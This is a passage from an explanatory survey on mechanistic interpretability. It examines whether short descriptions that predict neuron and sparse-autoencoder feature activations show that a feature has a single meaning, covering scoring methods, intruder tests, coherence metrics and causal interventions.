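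The average score rose 68%, from 0.059 with a single label per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of the longer formulas corrected errors. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", but the longer formulas showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

Other formulas just collected unrelated things, which can also raise the score. Adding a label with OR raises intersection over union whenever the ratio of new correct pixels to new wrong ones is higher than the current score. At a score of 0.06, seven new correct pixels for every hundred new wrong ones are enough.

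Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons along with their ten-label formulas. They judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 fired on at least some unrelated ones. Accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds in the examples they print. One coherent formula, "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower", scores 0.06, while one polysemantic formula, "bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront", scores 0.08.

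A language model that has to describe several triggers in one short phrase can choose a noun that covers them all, such as "places of business" for a bakery, a bank vault and a shopfront, or write "words related to" some broad topic. *NeuronScope* argues that the usual method produces vague generalizations because it demands a single description.

A vague phrase should lose points for false alarms. By the same algebra as above, the simulation score of a rare feature with equal firings is about

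$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

But the usual test excerpts hide most false alarms, because features fire far more often in them than in ordinary text. Suppose a phrase fits every token on which a feature fires and also 0.2% of all other tokens. In ten excerpts with 640 tokens and ten firings in total, the phrase produces one or two false alarms and scores about 0.94. If the feature fires on one token in 10,000 in ordinary text, the phrase's precision there is about 5%, and its score falls to 0.22.

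The phrase "related to" also leaves the scorer to decide, text by text, which words count. A high score may then partly reflect the scorer's good guesses about what a feature of this sort would probably fire on.

### Looking for several meanings directly

Zhang and Wang give a general reason why no score of this kind can show that a feature has a single meaning. They define a description's value as its score minus the score of an uninformative guess. This calculation uses the description, the test inputs and the feature's activations, but not the number of concepts the feature responds to. A positive value is evidence that the description captures something about the feature, but it doesn't rule out that the feature also responds to other things.

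Their own ranking test, described in the previous section, is harder to pass. The explainer is given a feature's top 20 texts, and the judge ranks different texts, chosen so that even rare features have some positive examples. The features that carry most of the activation scored slightly worse on this test than the rest.

The gap of 2.3 points is small, and only 65% of the individual SAEs show a gap in that direction. It also depends heavily on the models used. When Zhang and Wang tested six SAEs with different combinations of explainer and judge, the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points.

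The gap may not reflect the number of meanings. A feature can do badly because it responds to one thing that the explainer failed to describe. The judge must also predict how strongly the feature fires, and a feature for one concept may vary in strength for reasons that no short phrase would cover. On two SAEs that the ranking test had already picked out, with gaps of about 12 and 10 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features found almost no gap. That might mean that yes-or-no tests miss extra meanings, as Zhang and Wang suspect, or only that they don't measure strength. The ranking test also doesn't penalize lists, so a judge told that a feature fires on "Socrates or Los Angeles" could rank the texts perfectly.

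The check on synthetic data is more informative, because it uses neither descriptions nor a judge. Zhang and Wang generated activations from 128 known concepts and trained 210 SAEs on them. For each feature they found the concept most reliably present when it fires, then scored the feature on new data:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{r_c - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here *r*ₖ is the share of the feature's firings in which the chosen concept *c* is present (*k* stands for *c*), and *p*ₖ is the share of all examples in which it is present. A feature scores 1 if it fires only when the concept is present, even if it covers just part of the concept, and about 0 if it fires independently of the concept.

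The features that carry most of the activation had an average containment between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on the SAE's size, and the rest averaged between 0.10 and 0.11. The first group scored lower consistently enough that chance is a very unlikely explanation. But both groups' averages are close to zero. If a concept is present in 5% of examples, a containment of 0.1 means that it is present in only 14.5% of the feature's firings. These SAEs separated the concepts badly, so the comparison is between two groups of impure features.

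A second analysis, of 105 of these SAEs, bears more directly on the criterion. Zhang and Wang measured how well each feature's activations correlate with the best single concept and with the best pair of concepts joined by "or". They chose the concepts using half the data and measured the correlations on the other half.

| Features | Best single concept | Best "A or B" pair |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter that carries most of the activation | 0.447 | 0.616 |
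| All others | 0.273 | 0.363 |

Naming a second concept improves prediction in both groups, so descriptions that list concepts have an advantage. One concept also predicts the high-activation features better than it predicts the others, even though the containment scores show that those features are less likely to fire within one concept. This happens because covering only part of a concept lowers a feature's correlation but not its containment score. Using correlation to decide which group is more monosemantic would therefore give the wrong answer.

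A different approach is to write several descriptions of each feature and see how much they differ. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and use a language model to turn each into a list of numbers representing its content. They sort the excerpts into five clusters by similarity, and another language model describes each cluster. They then compare the five descriptions using the same kind of numerical comparison, and the feature counts as more monosemantic if the descriptions are close in meaning.

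For example, OpenAI had labeled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but the new descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues compared each feature's activations on texts written to fit a description and on control texts. The score is the chance that a fitting text activates the feature more strongly than a control text, so guessing would give 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, while the descriptions by Bills and colleagues, one per neuron, averaged 0.64.

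The comparison favors the new method because it counts only the best of five descriptions. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average over all five correct descriptions was also 0.65, no better than the old single descriptions. At least one of the five is therefore usually informative, but many of the others probably don't name anything the neuron reliably responds to, so five different descriptions are not evidence of five meanings.

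The results for SAE features are weaker. In Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for a Google model, the best of each feature's five descriptions scored 0.54 on average, and all five averaged 0.43, which is below chance. These features still received the study's highest scores for monosemanticity, because their descriptions were the most similar to each other. But descriptions that fail to predict a feature's activations are poor evidence about its meaning, even when they agree.

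The clusters may also divide texts by topic rather than by what activates the feature. A neuron that fires on one word in recipes, contracts and match reports could get three descriptions. In the only human check, one team member rated six features without seeing the model's descriptions. The ratings agreed well with the automatic measure, but six features are too few to establish much.

*NeuronScope* lets the number of meanings vary. A language model drafts a broad description with every plausible trigger, splits it into single conditions and groups similar ones. It then rewrites each group's description several times, using the neuron's activations as feedback. The method finds an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Rewriting raised the correlation with real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 but didn't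 change the number of meanings, which the grouping step had already set. A neuron may therefore appear to have more meanings if the first draft lists more triggers. The figures make it unlikely that most neurons have one meaning, but they aren't reliable counts of the meanings each neuron has.

### What counts as one concept?

All of these methods need some way to decide whether two triggers belong together. Rejecting every description that needs the word "or" doesn't work, because whether a concept needs an "or" depends on which words are already in the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with two invented words. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colors exchanged. "Grue" looks like an artificial combination of two properties, but for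 someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the artificial one, since it means grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise.

The same trick works for features. Suppose a feature fires on both violins and scalpels. If we coin the word "viopel" for anything that is a violin or a scalpel, we can describe the feature in one word. We could then define a violin as a viopel that makes music. One could object that nobody uses the word "viopel". Goodman gave a similar answer, that we should trust the predicates people have long used successfully to make predictions. This is sensible advice for choosing descriptions, but it makes the number of a feature's meanings depend partly on the history of human language, and networks may well group things in ways that people never needed a word for.

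Similarity is the other obvious rule, and Goodman objected to it too. In a collection of everything that is red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden, any two things share at least one of the three properties, yet nobody would call the collection one kind of thing. A measure that compares descriptions in pairs, as PRISM does, could give a high score to a feature that responds to such a collection.

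A more ordinary problem is that concepts can be more or less general. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a specific concept as a subset of a general one, as lemons are a subset of citrus fruit, and calls a unit polysemantic only if its concepts are unrelated. Under this definition, a feature that fires on lemons and limes is not polysemantic, because both are citrus fruit. But violins and scalpels also belong to a common larger set, the things people hold in their hands, so set inclusion alone can't distinguish a proper category from a convenient one.

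SAEs don't give us a fixed list of basic concepts that we could use to count a feature's meanings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They found that some of these features added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others mostly repeated what it already had in a more specific form. In an earlier example, a feature for base64 text splits in a larger SAE into separate features for letters, for digits and for encoded ordinary text. "Base64" is a good short description of the original feature, and each of the three narrower features has a good one too. If having three narrower versions counts as having three meanings, most features that we call monosemantic will lose that label when someone trains a bigger SAE.

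Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, to see whether those directions have parts. The direction for "Einstein" breaks down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These parts apply together, so the feature fires on Einstein and not on every scientist or every mention of Germany. This differs from the polysemanticity that concerns the critics, in which a feature fires when *either* of two unrelated things is present. Still, the result makes it harder to say which units are basic, and Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of an SAE's size is subjective.

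Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features.

Another way to count a neuron's meanings is to look at which earlier units contribute to its activation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this in image networks. For each input that strongly activates a neuron, it multiplies every activation in the previous layer by its connection weight, which gives each unit's exact contribution. It then groups inputs with similar contributions, using an algorithm that chooses the number of groups. The method needs no descriptions or vocabulary, but it assumes that different concepts produce different patterns of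 contributions and that each pattern corresponds to one concept. A neuron that detects vertical rails might receive its input from one set of units for cradles and another for fire escapes, and would then appear to have two meanings.

### Fixing the vocabulary and the length

Defenders of the criterion can reply that it doesn't need a theory of concepts. We could agree on a vocabulary and a maximum length before testing, and call a feature monosemantic if a description within those limits predicts its activations well. The limits would exclude "viopel" and long lists. This does make the question answerable. Zhang and Wang similarly define a single meaning relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

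Mu and Andreas kept the vocabulary fixed and varied the length, so their study shows how well this works in practice. With a limit of one label, the sports-field neuron is named "bullring", which is much too narrow. When the limit is ten, the method also gives formulas to 40 neurons that fire on unrelated things.

The vocabulary can also make a neuron with one meaning look as if it has several. Among the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas judged meaningful, 28 had formulas whose labels seemed unrelated although the image regions had something visible in common. The rail detector, for example, has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because no label for vertical rails existed. The 40 polysemantic neurons also had formulas with seemingly unrelated labels, so a reader with only the formulas could not have told them apart from these 28, which make up 41% of the combined 68.

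Natural language has a far larger vocabulary, which should reduce such errors, and a length limit seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Zhang and Wang asked an explainer for descriptions of at most 15, 30 and 60 words for the same 2,240 features. Ranking accuracy rose only from 57.3% at the 15-word limit to 60.2% at the 60-word limit. This is some evidence that long lists are not the main reason that features pass. However, the descriptions differed less in length than the limits did, averaging 23 words under the 15-word limit and 35 under the 60-word limit.

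Even under a strict length limit, a description can be a list rather than a category. "Instruments held in the hand" and "flutes, clarinets, trumpets, violins, scalpels" are both five words long, and both perfectly predict the invented feature's activations on the texts in the first section. If the feature responds to hand-held instruments in general, it should also fire on tweezers and thermometers in new texts. If it doesn't, the broad phrase is wrong, but the list still fits. To reject the list, we would have to judge that scalpels don't belong with the other four.

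## The case that it is too strict: single-meaning features without a good short description

Some critics object that features with one meaning can fail the test. This leaves the criterion itself untouched and applies only to its converse:

$$f \text{ is monosemantic} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } E \text{ with } \mathrm{length}(E)\le L \text{ and } S(E,f;Q)\ge\tau$$

One feature with a single meaning but no good short description would show that predictive success is not necessary for a single meaning, though it could still be sufficient.

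A low score shows only that the explainer's phrase did badly with a particular scorer. Anyone who concludes from it that the feature has several meanings is also assuming that no better short phrase exists.

### Concepts without a short name

Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility of "alien features", real units of a network's computation that people find hard to understand. They note that some features look incomprehensible until someone proposes the right hypothesis, but they doubt that this explains most of the confusing cases. One image neuron, for example, responds to both cats and cars. They can't rule out that a cat's paw and the front of a car have something deep in common, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network grouped unrelated things.

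There is some evidence that machines have useful concepts that people have not named. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any human, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters. This makes it plausible that language models have such concepts too, but it doesn't show that any particular low-scoring feature is one of them.

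*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. It treats the whole field as depending on the conjecture that networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to their behavior. The converse of the criterion requires much more than this conjecture, namely that every single-meaning feature has a short translation.

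Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept if the description can be long and cumbersome. Their example is having to describe a house each time because the word "house" doesn't exist. They recommend coining new words. A new word for a nameless concept would fit any length limit, but the scorer would first have to learn what it means, probably from examples that would then serve as the description.

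The clearest real cases come from a restricted vocabulary. For example, Mu and Andreas's rail detector seemed to detect three unrelated things because their labels had no entry for rails. English does have a phrase for what that neuron detects, so the case doesn't show that English lacks words needed to describe features in language models.

### Features with a simple effect

An output feature has an easily described effect on the model's output, but the inputs that activate it are not easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Activating it makes the model write words associated with reputation, but its detection score is 0.6, closer to the median for random descriptions than to the median for real ones.

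Many kinds of text can lead up to a word about reputation. To say exactly which ones activate the feature, an explainer would have to approximate what the model computes in all the layers before it, which gets harder as models become more capable. The feature's effect may stay simple, so researchers sometimes write descriptions from effects instead.

But this doesn't prove that the feature lacks a short input description. The feature fires where words about reputation are likely to come next, and "text where the next word probably concerns reputation" is a short description of its inputs. A scorer that is a good language model could apply that description, at least where its predictions match Gemma's. The explainer may have looked for the wrong kind of pattern.

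Other work supports the distinction between features that track inputs and features that shape outputs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores based on the tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well the feature's activations match those tokens, and the output score measures how well its effect on generated text matches them. Features with high output scores were much better for steering (changing a feature's activation to influence what the model writes). Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. A test based only on inputs will tend to favor features that track inputs.

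### Correct phrases and varying strengths

A phrase can identify every firing of a feature and still get a mediocre simulation score, because it doesn't predict how strong each firing is. Suppose a feature fires on a small fraction *p* of tokens, with an average strength of μ and a standard deviation of σ among the firings. The scorer predicts 1 on exactly those tokens and 0 elsewhere. The covariance between real and predicted activations is *p*μ(1 − *p*), and the variances are *p*(μ² + σ²) − *p*²μ² and *p*(1 − *p*), so

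$$r = \frac{\mu\sqrt{1-p}}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2-p\mu^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}}$$

If all firings are equally strong, the score is 1. If their strengths are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, it is 0.87. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones, their standard deviation σ equals their mean μ and the score is 0.71. A description that misses half the firings of a feature with constant strength also scores 0.71. The simulation score alone therefore can't show whether a description misses a meaning or only fails to predict how strongly the feature fires. Detection can, because a perfect scorer would get 1 for the feature with varying strengths and 0.75 for the one whose description misses half its firings.

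Paulo and colleagues defend yes-or-no tests by arguing that predicting whether a sparse feature is "on" or "off" could capture most of the variance in its activations. By the formula above, this is true when σ is smaller than μ.

Strength sometimes follows differences within one concept. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron in an image network that responds mostly to birds, with different kinds of birds at different levels of activation. "Birds" would be a fair name for it but a poor guide to its strength. The paper instead predicts activations with a weighted sum of up to ten concepts,

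$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where *P*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that concept *c*ᵢ is present in image *x*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The same formula also handles a neuron that fires strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. It therefore predicts strength without settling whether the concepts belong together.

Graded features can also mislead the explainer. Jedryszek and Crook studied SAE features from a model that predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids, in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Seven of the 17 features they examined closely were graded, meaning they activated strongly on an amino acid in some contexts and weakly on many of its other occurrences. The explainer named the right amino acid every time, but it usually added a context, such as a binding site. Biological databases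 supported the added context for only two of the six graded features where it could be tested, compared with nine of the ten features that fire only in particular contexts.

### Vague phrases and weak models

Huang and colleagues give "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" as a typical description of a GPT-2 XL neuron. This description could mean that the neuron fires only on periods, or that it fires mostly on periods but also on question marks. Huang and colleagues also found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza ingredients, all Italian food, or both.

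How much this ambiguity lowers a score depends on the test texts. Suppose a neuron fires only on periods, but the scorer predicts that it also fires on question marks and exclamation marks. If periods make up 90% of sentence endings, precision is 0.9 and the simulation score is about √0.9, or 0.95. In a test with equal numbers of periods and question marks, the score falls to 0.71. Another of the descriptions is "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". Suppose that neuron fires only on Shanghai, but the scorer predicts that it fires on all place names. If one place name in 200 is Shanghai, the score is about 0.07.

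For example, the explainer that Paulo and colleagues used described a feature from an early layer of Gemma 2 9B as verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. The feature fires mostly on phrases like "is needed". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the scorer could see the marked verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because so many sentences contain a verb that might fit.

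More precise language doesn't necessarily make descriptions more accurate. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an explainer write descriptions in a small formal language, with separate symbols for an exact string, all forms of a word and a category of meaning, and ways to combine these or restrict them to a context. The median description was 41 characters long, against 139 and 55 for two methods that use ordinary language, and accuracy was about the same as for the better of the two. This suggests that vagueness isn't the main cause of low scores, although the formal language still names its categories in ordinary words, and the models had learned it only from a short prompt.

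The models that write and apply the descriptions matter too. OpenAI reported that average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. Paulo and colleagues later compared several models in each role. These are their median scores:

| Role | Model or person | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
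| Explainer | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Explainer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Explainer | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Replacing the smallest model with the middle one raises the fuzzing score by 0.06 in either role, enough to move many features across a cut-off even though the network is unchanged. Fuzzing and detection scores barely improve beyond that with a stronger model, or even with human descriptions, so weak explainers probably don't account for most of the remaining errors on those two tests. Simulation scores keep rising, which fits the idea that how strongly a feature activates is harder to describe than whether it activates. All these models date from 2024, and the prompts were not tuned for Claude, so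 current models might do better.

The examples given to the explainer can matter more than the explainer itself. For one feature, Llama 3.1 70B received a random sample of activating texts and wrote a vague description about prepositions, articles and words that signal possession or quantity. That description scored 0.54 on detection, close to chance. Given the strongest examples instead, the same model wrote a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89. The first description's low score was therefore not a good reason to call the feature polysemantic. Paulo and colleagues also expect their method to miss features that depend on long passages, because the explainer receives only 32 tokens at a time.

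### Finding the odd one out

Defenders of the converse can reply that without a description, no one is justified in saying "one concept". A person who claims that a feature has a single meaning but can't say what it is seems to be asking others to take the claim on trust. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a similar view, which they summarize as "We can't understand what we can't describe."

But people often recognize a kind of thing before they can define it, and researchers can test this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a feature as interpretable if people can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating texts from others. Their test works as follows:

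1. Divide the feature's activation range into ten parts and choose one at random.
2. Take four texts of 32 tokens from that part, with the activating tokens marked.
3. Add an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one, and mark a similar number of its tokens at random.
4. Shuffle the five texts and ask a person or a language model to pick the intruder.

The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 20%. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, and averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

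Human scores on this test correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. These correlations are low enough that some features could have texts that clearly belong together but descriptions that score badly. But some of the disagreement is noise, because with about 15 trials per feature, a human score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

The test is also lenient about second meanings. Suppose a feature fires equally often on two unrelated concepts, and an ideal judge can always see which texts share one. The four activating texts all show the same concept 12.5% of the time, and the intruder is then obvious. They split two and two 37.5% of the time, so the intruder is the only text without a partner. In the remaining 50%, they split three and one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the lone activating text. The expected accuracy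 is

$$0.125 + 0.375 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

This is higher than the human average for real features. If one concept accounts for 90% of the firings, the same calculation gives 85%. So a good score shows that the texts are not a random mixture, but not that they have only one thing in common.

Taking all four texts from the same part of the activation range can hide a second meaning completely. The neuron that fires strongly on snow and weakly on dogs would look coherent at both activation levels. Paulo and Belrose have a variant that could catch this, in which all five texts activate the feature but one, the intruder, comes from a different part of the range. The judge should do no better than chance if the feature responds to one thing and is either on or off, but if the feature measures the degree of one thing, texts from distant parts of the range should be easy to tell apart, whichever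 part the intruder comes from.

Llama 3.1 70B found the one weak example among four strong ones up to 51% of the time. It found the one strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both on-or-off and monosemantic, and they find no clear evidence of perfect graded features either. The model may have done worse than guessing because weak activations come from more varied texts, which would make the strong example look like the most typical of the five.

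The result also depends on what the judge counts as similar. Jedryszek and Crook gave a version of the test to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On control features that each respond to a known amino acid, it scored 17% when limited to 16 tokens per answer and 97% when allowed 512. On 141 ordinary features, a simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids scored 36.3%, slightly better than the model's 34.3%. The model apparently relied on the most obvious shared property, and Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acid. The equivalent for text would be an intruder that contains the same word in a different context.

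Their results also show that a feature can fail a coherence test and still have a good description. One feature scored 42% on the odd-one-out test, below their pass mark of 50%, but databases supported its description as a detector of zinc-binding sites.

### Measuring coherence without a judge

A judge is not strictly necessary. Paulo and Belrose also used a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. For an activating text **q**, they compare its average similarity to *N* other activating texts **e**⁺ and to *N* non-activating texts **e**⁻:

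$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^-)\right)$$

They do the reverse for a non-activating text and use the two results to measure how well similarity separates the groups. This method is fast, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human odd-one-out scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude. The small model represents each text as a whole, and its representation largely leaves out which token activated the feature.

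The Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* introduced in July 2026, avoids a separate model by using the SAE's own features. It is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who treated similarity as a matter of shared and distinctive properties. The paper tests it only on image models. For each image *n*, let *B*ₙ be the set of features whose activation exceeds their own average in the training data. The similarity of two images is

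$$T(B_i,B_j) = \frac{|B_i\cap B_j|}{|B_i\cap B_j| + \alpha|B_i\setminus B_j| + \beta|B_j\setminus B_i|}$$

The paper sets α and β to 1, so *T* is the number of features the two images share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A feature's score is the average of *T* over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

The paper compares this score with an older one that uses a separate image model to measure how similar images are, and so depends heavily on the model chosen. The average similarity between images is 0.52 with CLIP but 0.07 with DINOv3, so the same set of images can be rated much more coherent with one model than with the other. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the new and old scores had a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

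The researchers also removed the feature that a classifier relied on most for each class of image. Accuracy on that class fell more in SAEs with higher average Tversky scores, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.84 for the three image models. This supports using the average score to compare whole SAEs, but it doesn't validate the scores of individual features.

The method relies on images of one concept also resembling each other in other ways. The paper's example is a feature for bird wings, which often appear with beaks and feathers. This fails for concepts that occur in many settings. Suppose a feature fires on anything red, and each image activates ten features. A red apple and a fire engine might share only the feature for red, so *T* is 1/19, or about 0.05, the same as for two images that share only a polysemantic feature. *T* can also be high for a feature with two meanings, such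 as one that fires on both violins and conductors. If a picture of a violin and a picture of a conductor also share five features for concert halls, *T* is 6/14, or about 0.43.

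## The case that the feature's effects must be tested as well

Scores for descriptions and for coherence depend only on when a feature fires. A feature that fires on legal terms carries information about legal terms, but the rest of the network may not use that information, or may use it for something else. Some researchers therefore think we should also change the feature's activation and check that the output changes as the description predicts. This is a good reason to test effects when the claim is about what a feature does in the network, but a weaker one when the claim is about how many things the feature responds to.

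### Information that the network may not use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the information that neurons encode with the information that a model uses. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model. For grammatical properties such as gender and tense, they ranked the 768 neurons in a layer in three ways. Two rankings came from classifiers trained to predict the property from the activations. The third used only the difference in each neuron's average activation between, for example, masculine and feminine words.

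One of the classifiers Antverg and Belinkov tested was best at finding small sets of neurons that predict the property. But when they changed the activations of the top neurons in each ranking, the simple ranking usually had more effect on the model's output. For Spanish gender in an early layer, changing 50 neurons from the simple ranking turned 37% of the model's predictions into the right word with the wrong gender. Changing 80 neurons from the best-predicting classifier's ranking did this for only 25%. The information the neurons encoded overlapped with the information the model used, but the two weren't the same.

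A description's score is evidence only of the information a feature encodes. Barez and colleagues urge caution about what we conclude from finding information in a network, because almost everything carries information about many things. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about streets, so on Yetman's account the map represents the streets and not the ink.

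The same problem arises when two descriptions predict a feature's activations equally well. If legal terms in the test texts nearly always appear in formal writing, "legal terms" and "formal writing" may get similar scores. The feature's effects could help us choose between the two descriptions.

### Three conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

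1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

Researchers test whether activations carry information about a property by training a classifier to predict the property from the activations and trying it on new inputs. A predictive description works in the opposite direction, from the text to the activation, but provides the same kind of evidence. If knowing the property reduces uncertainty about the activation, knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property by the same amount.

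To test whether the system uses the information, researchers remove it and check whether the system gets worse at its task. Removing only this information is difficult because the same activations carry information about other properties. Researchers also don't know how the later layers extract the information. Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information available to every successful classifier that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

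The last condition is needed because a system can carry plenty of information and still be wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) describes someone wearing prisms that make them reach to the left for an object on the right. This person's internal state carries as much information about the scene as that of someone without prisms, so we can't call the state mistaken based on the amount of information it carries.

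Precision and recall count every mismatch against the description, even when the mismatch arises because the network has misrepresented its input. In Harding's invented example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose a feature with the description "verbs" fires on that word. Recall would fall, just as it would if the feature had a second meaning. If lowering the feature's activation made BERT classify the sentence as grammatical, we would have some reason to think that the feature stands for verbs and that the network misrepresented "waltzes".

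Yetman's four conditions for representation cover information and its role in behavior, but they don't require that a representation can be wrong. A defender of the criterion still needs a way to tell the network's mistakes from the description's, and activation records alone don't provide one.

### Three ways to change a feature

The three common interventions follow the same steps and differ in the value they give the feature:

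1. Run the network on a text up to the feature's layer, and record the layer's activations **x** and the feature's activation *f*.
2. Choose a new value *v* for the feature.
3. Move the layer's activations along the feature's direction **d**:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + (v-f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original one.

For a single neuron, step 3 just replaces one number with another.

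**Ablation** sets *v* to 0. The network's output should change if it relies on the feature for this text. Ablation can't test the feature's effects on texts where *v* is already 0.

**Steering** sets *v* to a high value. If a feature for Arabic script promotes Arabic output, raising *v* should make the network write Arabic. Bricken and colleagues used both ablation and steering on their Arabic feature.

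**Interchange** sets *v* to the feature's activation on another text, called the source. The text being changed is called the base. If the feature carries the information that distinguishes the two texts, the output for the base should become the one that fits the source. This prediction is more specific than "the output will get worse" or "the output will contain more Arabic", so it is less likely to come true by accident.

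### The year after 2023

Huang and colleagues illustrate interchange with a neuron described as responding to years. The base prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024, and the source prompt is "The year after 2000 is", which it completes with 2001. We record the neuron's activation on the source prompt, then run the model on the base prompt and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, this neuron alone doesn't determine the year.

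The success rate is the share of pairs for which the swap produces the source's answer. For a set *P* of pairs with base *b* and source *s*,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)=M(s)\big]$$

Here *M*(*s*) is the model's answer to the source, and *M* with the subscript *a* ← *a*(*s*) is the model with neuron *a* set to its activation on the source. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Four different years give 12 ordered pairs, so if nine swaps succeed, the rate is 0.75. The model must solve the task perfectly before any swap, or its own errors would distort the rate.

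The test can be stricter than the description it checks. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on every year and 0 on everything else. "Years" describes its activations perfectly, but replacing its activation on one year with its activation on another changes nothing, so the success rate is 0. The neuron encodes whether there is a year, but not which one. Huang and colleagues also allow fillers such as "college", which can test this weaker claim. We could give the neuron its activation from "The year after college is" and see whether the model stops answering 2024.

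Huang and colleagues count swaps that work on a single task as strong evidence for a description. Failure on one task is weaker evidence against it, because the neuron might matter for some other task, but repeated failures should reduce our confidence.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

Perhaps the fullest case for the meaning of any neurons concerns a family in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron seems to detect curves at a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. A description that predicts their activations would supply only some of this evidence.

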